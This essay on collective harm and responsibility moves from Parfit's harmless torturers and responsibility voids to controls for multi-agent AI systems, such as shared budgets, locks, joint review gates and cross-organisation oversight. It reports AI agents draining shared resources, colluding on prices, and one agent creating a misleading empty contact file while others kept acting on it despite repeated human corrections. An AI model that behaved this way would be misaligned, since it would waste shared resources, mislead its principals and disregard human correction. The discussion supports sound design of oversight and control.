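In some harms, no participant's contribution makes a noticeable difference. The best-known example comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A thousand torturers each had one victim, whose pain they turned up a thousand times in steps too small to feel. Now each torturer presses a button that turns up every victim's pain by one such step. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes any victim's pain perceptibly worse.

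Parfit thought the torturers obviously still act wrongly. He concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if nobody could notice the effect of that act alone. On this view, a torturer has to know that enough others are pressing their buttons, but doesn't have to find out what difference his own press makes.

In *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), Shelly Kagan replied that ordinary reasoning about consequences is enough. If no button press ever changed how a victim felt, a thousand presses could not take him from comfort to agony. So some presses must make a difference, and each torturer risks making one of them. Julia Nefsky objected that there may be no such press. "In severe pain" is a vague description, like "bald", and a man can go bald without the loss of any single hair making him bald.

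Kagan's reasoning works best when costs rise in clear steps. Suppose a company has to rent another machine for $500 after every 1,000 requests its agents send. Most requests cost nothing extra, but an agent that doesn't know where the count stands should expect each one to cost 50 cents. The philosopher Mark Budolfson has pointed out that this average can mislead when there is a lot of slack. If the company has far more machines than it needs, the chance that one more request makes it rent another is close to zero.

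This dispute matters for rules that ask each agent to avoid harmful actions. If each agent checks only whether its own request will noticeably slow the server, they will all send every request. A quota on total requests avoids this problem, because whoever sets it needs to know the requests' combined effect but doesn't have to settle what each one does.

### When nobody is responsible

Several people's actions may together cause a harm for which none of them is responsible. Braham and van Hees (2018), in *Voids or Fragmentation*, call this a responsibility void. Van de Poel, Nihlén Fahlquist and colleagues (2011), in *The Problem of Many Hands*, similarly describe a gap in the distribution of responsibility, with climate change as their example.

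Braham and van Hees hold a person responsible for an outcome if she could act intentionally and tell right from wrong, her conduct was one of the causes, and she had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to contribute to it. In their example, two friends forget to agree on which of two equally likely places to meet at, and go to different ones. Neither had a better option, so neither is responsible for the missed meeting. The two agents that delete both backups did have a better option, because either could have kept its copy. If software agents can't be responsible for anything, we can apply the same conditions to the people who gave them their permissions.

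Braham and van Hees then ask whether better procedures could prevent such voids. They would also like responsibility to be uniform, meaning that everyone responsible for some feature of the outcome is responsible for the same features. They prove that a procedure with uniform responsibility and no voids must have a dictator, someone who can force any outcome. A group that wants to share decisions and always have someone to hold responsible must therefore accept that its members may be responsible for different things. This isn't always a serious loss, since people who did different things often should answer for different things. The theorem shows that a void or uneven responsibility can occur, but not how often.

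Committee decisions often avoid responsibility voids, in which no member can be held responsible for what the group decides. Suppose three people vote on whether a job candidate is good at research, teaching and administration, and invite her if a majority says yes to each. Each member thinks she fails a different criterion, so all three would reject her, but every criterion gets two votes and she is invited. Philip Pettit considered this a void. Braham and van Hees disagree, because any member could have blocked the invitation by voting no on everything. *The problem of no hands* (Duijf and Van De Putte, 2021) proves that procedures like this one have no voids if people may vote strategically and the decision rule is monotonic, which roughly means that each criterion always counts in the same direction, but some other rules do have voids.

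Some philosophers reject the idea that responsibility has to start with individuals. For example, the 2011 paper *Joint responsibility without individual control* describes cases where people are jointly responsible for an outcome that none of them controls.

A designer may also be able to close the gap by changing who decides what, and when. Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, describe three factories and three lakes. Each factory must dump its waste into one of two lakes, and the fish in a lake die if two factories choose it:

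| Factory | Lakes it can use |
|---|---|
| F1 | A or B |
| F2 | B or C |
| F3 | A or C |

Mohsen and Naumov hold an agent responsible for a harm only if, at some point, it could have guaranteed that no harm would occur, whatever the others did. When all three factories choose at once, six of the eight combinations kill fish, and no factory is responsible for any of them. If they choose in order and see the earlier choices, F3 is responsible in two of the six cases, because the others' choices had left it a safe option. If one company controls both F2 and F3, it can always respond safely to F1, so it is responsible in all six harmful cases.

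Mohsen and Naumov extend this to "peer k-oversight", which requires at least k agents to be responsible for every harmful outcome. With k = 2, a single rogue or faulty agent can't cause harm unless another agent also fails to prevent it. They prove that if some division of control achieves this for a given k, then a division among just k agents does too, and they give a fast algorithm for finding one. The method assumes that every agent sees the earlier moves and knows all the possible outcomes. Having agents act in order also takes time, and the division can give a few agents many of the decisions.

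### Budgets, reservations and locks

Software can stop some joint harms before anyone has to assign blame. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of agents that share a daily pool of prepaid requests to an outside service. Each agent uses the pool whenever that helps with its own task, so the pool runs out long before the end of the day, and even the agents that used little have to stop. The paper also cites GovSim, a set of simulations in which language models shared a fishery, a pasture or a polluted environment. With neutral instructions, the models quickly used up the resource in most rounds, although they could have sustained it.

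A shared budget prevents permitted actions from adding up to harm by counting what all the agents use and refusing requests that would push the total over a limit. Pandey and colleagues' running total worked well for a single agent. With several agents, timing also matters. Even if the total is correct, two agents can both read it before either acts, and their combined use can then exceed the limit.

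A reservation closes this gap by checking the remaining allowance and deducting from it in a single step. When one factory asks for 50 grams, the counter goes from 40 to 90 before anyone else can read it. When the other factory then asks for 50, only 10 are available. Reservations need an expiry time, because an agent that crashes would otherwise hold its share forever.

The two backups need a lock, which lets only one agent at a time use a resource. Suppose each agent checks that two backups exist before deleting its own. Without a lock, both agents can check at the same moment, find two backups and delete them. Database engineers call this failure write skew. With a lock, B waits while A checks and deletes, then finds only one backup left and must keep it. The lock works only if someone has already told the software that the two files are copies of the same database.

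These controls are well understood, but they have drawbacks. If 30 agents queue for a lock and each holds it for two seconds, the last one waits 58 seconds. Agents can also block each other completely, for example if agent A holds the database and waits for the test server while agent B holds the server and waits for the database. Requiring all agents to request the two in the same order prevents this. A counter can reduce delays by handing out allowances in batches, but an agent may then be refused while another has a batch it isn't using.

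A shared counter can also leak information. If an agent's request fails, it learns that others have been busy. Giving each agent a fixed share would hide this, but it would bring back the wasted capacity that sharing avoids. Whoever runs the counter can favour some agents over others, so the agents' owners may want a record of its decisions.

### Checking effects and combined contributions

Budgets and locks protect resources that the designer has identified in advance. A more flexible approach is to predict what an action will do and block it if the predicted effect is harmful, whichever resource it targets. In Kanchi's incident queue, such a check would test whether a new severity rating would make the other agent miss its deadline. It could also let an agent help with another's incident, which an ownership rule forbids.

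Kanchi did not test such a check. The check would need information about how the system behaves, how severe each incident really is and what the other agents are likely to do next. It would also need a definition of harm, since an urgent incident should sometimes delay another.

Even an accurate predictor can cause many delays if harmful actions are rare. Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful, and the predictor blocks 95 per cent of harmful actions and 1 per cent of harmless ones. In a million actions, it blocks 95 of the 100 harmful ones and 9,999 harmless ones. A person reviewing the blocked actions would find about one harmful action in every 106. That much review may be worthwhile for database deletions, but not for every email.

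Another option is to send all the agents' contributions through one gate before anything takes effect. This joint review stopped every prohibited action in Zhang and colleagues' constructed cases. The gate has to recognise which contributions belong together, even when they arrive days apart. If one agent sends half of an access code on Monday and another sends the rest on Friday, the gate must either keep a record of Monday's message or delay it for days.

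Joint review also undermines one reason for having separate agents. If three agents hold different parts of a patient's record so that none has all of it, the gate may have access to the whole record, and an attacker who breaks into the gate gets everything. The gate could keep only labels for each piece's source, but then it may not detect what the pieces form together. The gate's operator can also block anybody's work. A company can limit this power through separation of duty, for example by requiring two people to approve any change to the gate's rules.

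### Agents from different organisations

A company can impose a shared budget or a gate on its own agents, but not on a competitor's. Reid and colleagues, of the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, prepared their framework for the Australian government, which published it in August 2026. For each kind of failure, it asks who is in a position to act. The answer depends on how much governance the agents have in common:

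| Setting | Who can impose a control on all agents |
|---|---|
| One organisation runs every agent | That organisation |
| Several organisations share an environment under agreed rules | The operator of the environment, or the members through their agreement |
| Agents meet on the open internet | Nobody |

A single organisation can still have trouble controlling its agents. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a summary of the framework, describes an experiment in which one agent asked another to use a contact list that didn't exist. The second agent created an empty file whose name suggested it should contain 93 contacts. The rest of the group took the file as evidence that someone had lost the data and began trying to recover it, although people repeatedly told them there had never been a list. The organisation can apply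 all the remedies for this itself, such as fixed message formats and a way to return to an earlier state.

When several organisations share an environment, restraint by one may achieve little. Reid and colleagues argue that a company whose agents conserve a shared resource will lose out to competitors whose agents don't. They therefore want the shared rules to require usage limits, and the shared infrastructure to enforce prices, quotas or rationing. They also want the infrastructure to slow or stop agents automatically when total use gets too high. To dampen sudden market swings, they suggest a compulsory delay between an agent's decision and its effect. This gives people and other agents time to respond, but it also holds up traders who need to act quickly, even when the market is calm.

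Price collusion needs outside control for a different reason, since the companies that run the agents profit from it. Reid and colleagues suggest that a marketplace monitor all its sellers' prices and suspend agents that seem to be colluding. But prices also move together when every seller's costs rise, so an automatic suspension could punish sellers that are competing normally. A marketplace that takes a percentage of every sale may also have little incentive to bring prices down.

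To see the whole pattern, someone has to collect data from organisations that would rather keep it private. Reid and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by Swift, a network that carries payment messages between banks, in which 13 banks looked for fraud together by sharing patterns instead of customer data. This suggests that finding a pattern across organisations doesn't always require their raw records. When the organisations are competitors, it also matters who receives the results. Germany's petrol prices and RealPage's rental data show that pooled data can help firms follow each other's prices, so a body that watches for collusion should not pass one seller's data on to the others.

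After a harm, investigators may also be unable to connect one company's logs with another's. Reid and colleagues recommend that every agent have an identity others can check, and that each organisation sign its own records so nobody can alter them unnoticed. This would at least show who vouched for each record.

The framework draws on published research and conversations with people in industry, and includes no test of how well these controls work together. Reid and colleagues also found that organisations still rarely connect agents to each other on purpose, so there is little experience to learn from. But some of the controls come from older systems with a better record. American stock exchanges, for example, already have a duty to act on the whole market. Their rules usually stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 or 13 per cent below the previous day's close,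 and for the rest of the day if it falls 20 per cent.

Those thresholds are public, whereas Reid and colleagues want the triggers for agents kept secret so that the agents can't exploit them. But secrecy also makes it harder for a company to plan for the triggers or to show that the operator applied them unfairly.

Nobody has a comparable duty for agents on the open internet. Reid and colleagues point out that no operator can stop a failure that spreads across several platforms, and that it is unclear whether the law would protect an operator who tried. No widely trusted body issues identities for agents, so an agent with a bad reputation may be able to return under a new name. Reid and colleagues suggest that a government-funded standards body could take on this problem, but say that none has. The framework makes no policy recommendations and leaves lawmakers to decide who should answer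 for harm that has no decisive contributor. Until they do, a company can limit what its own agents do on the open internet, or deal only with agents that follow the same voluntary standards.
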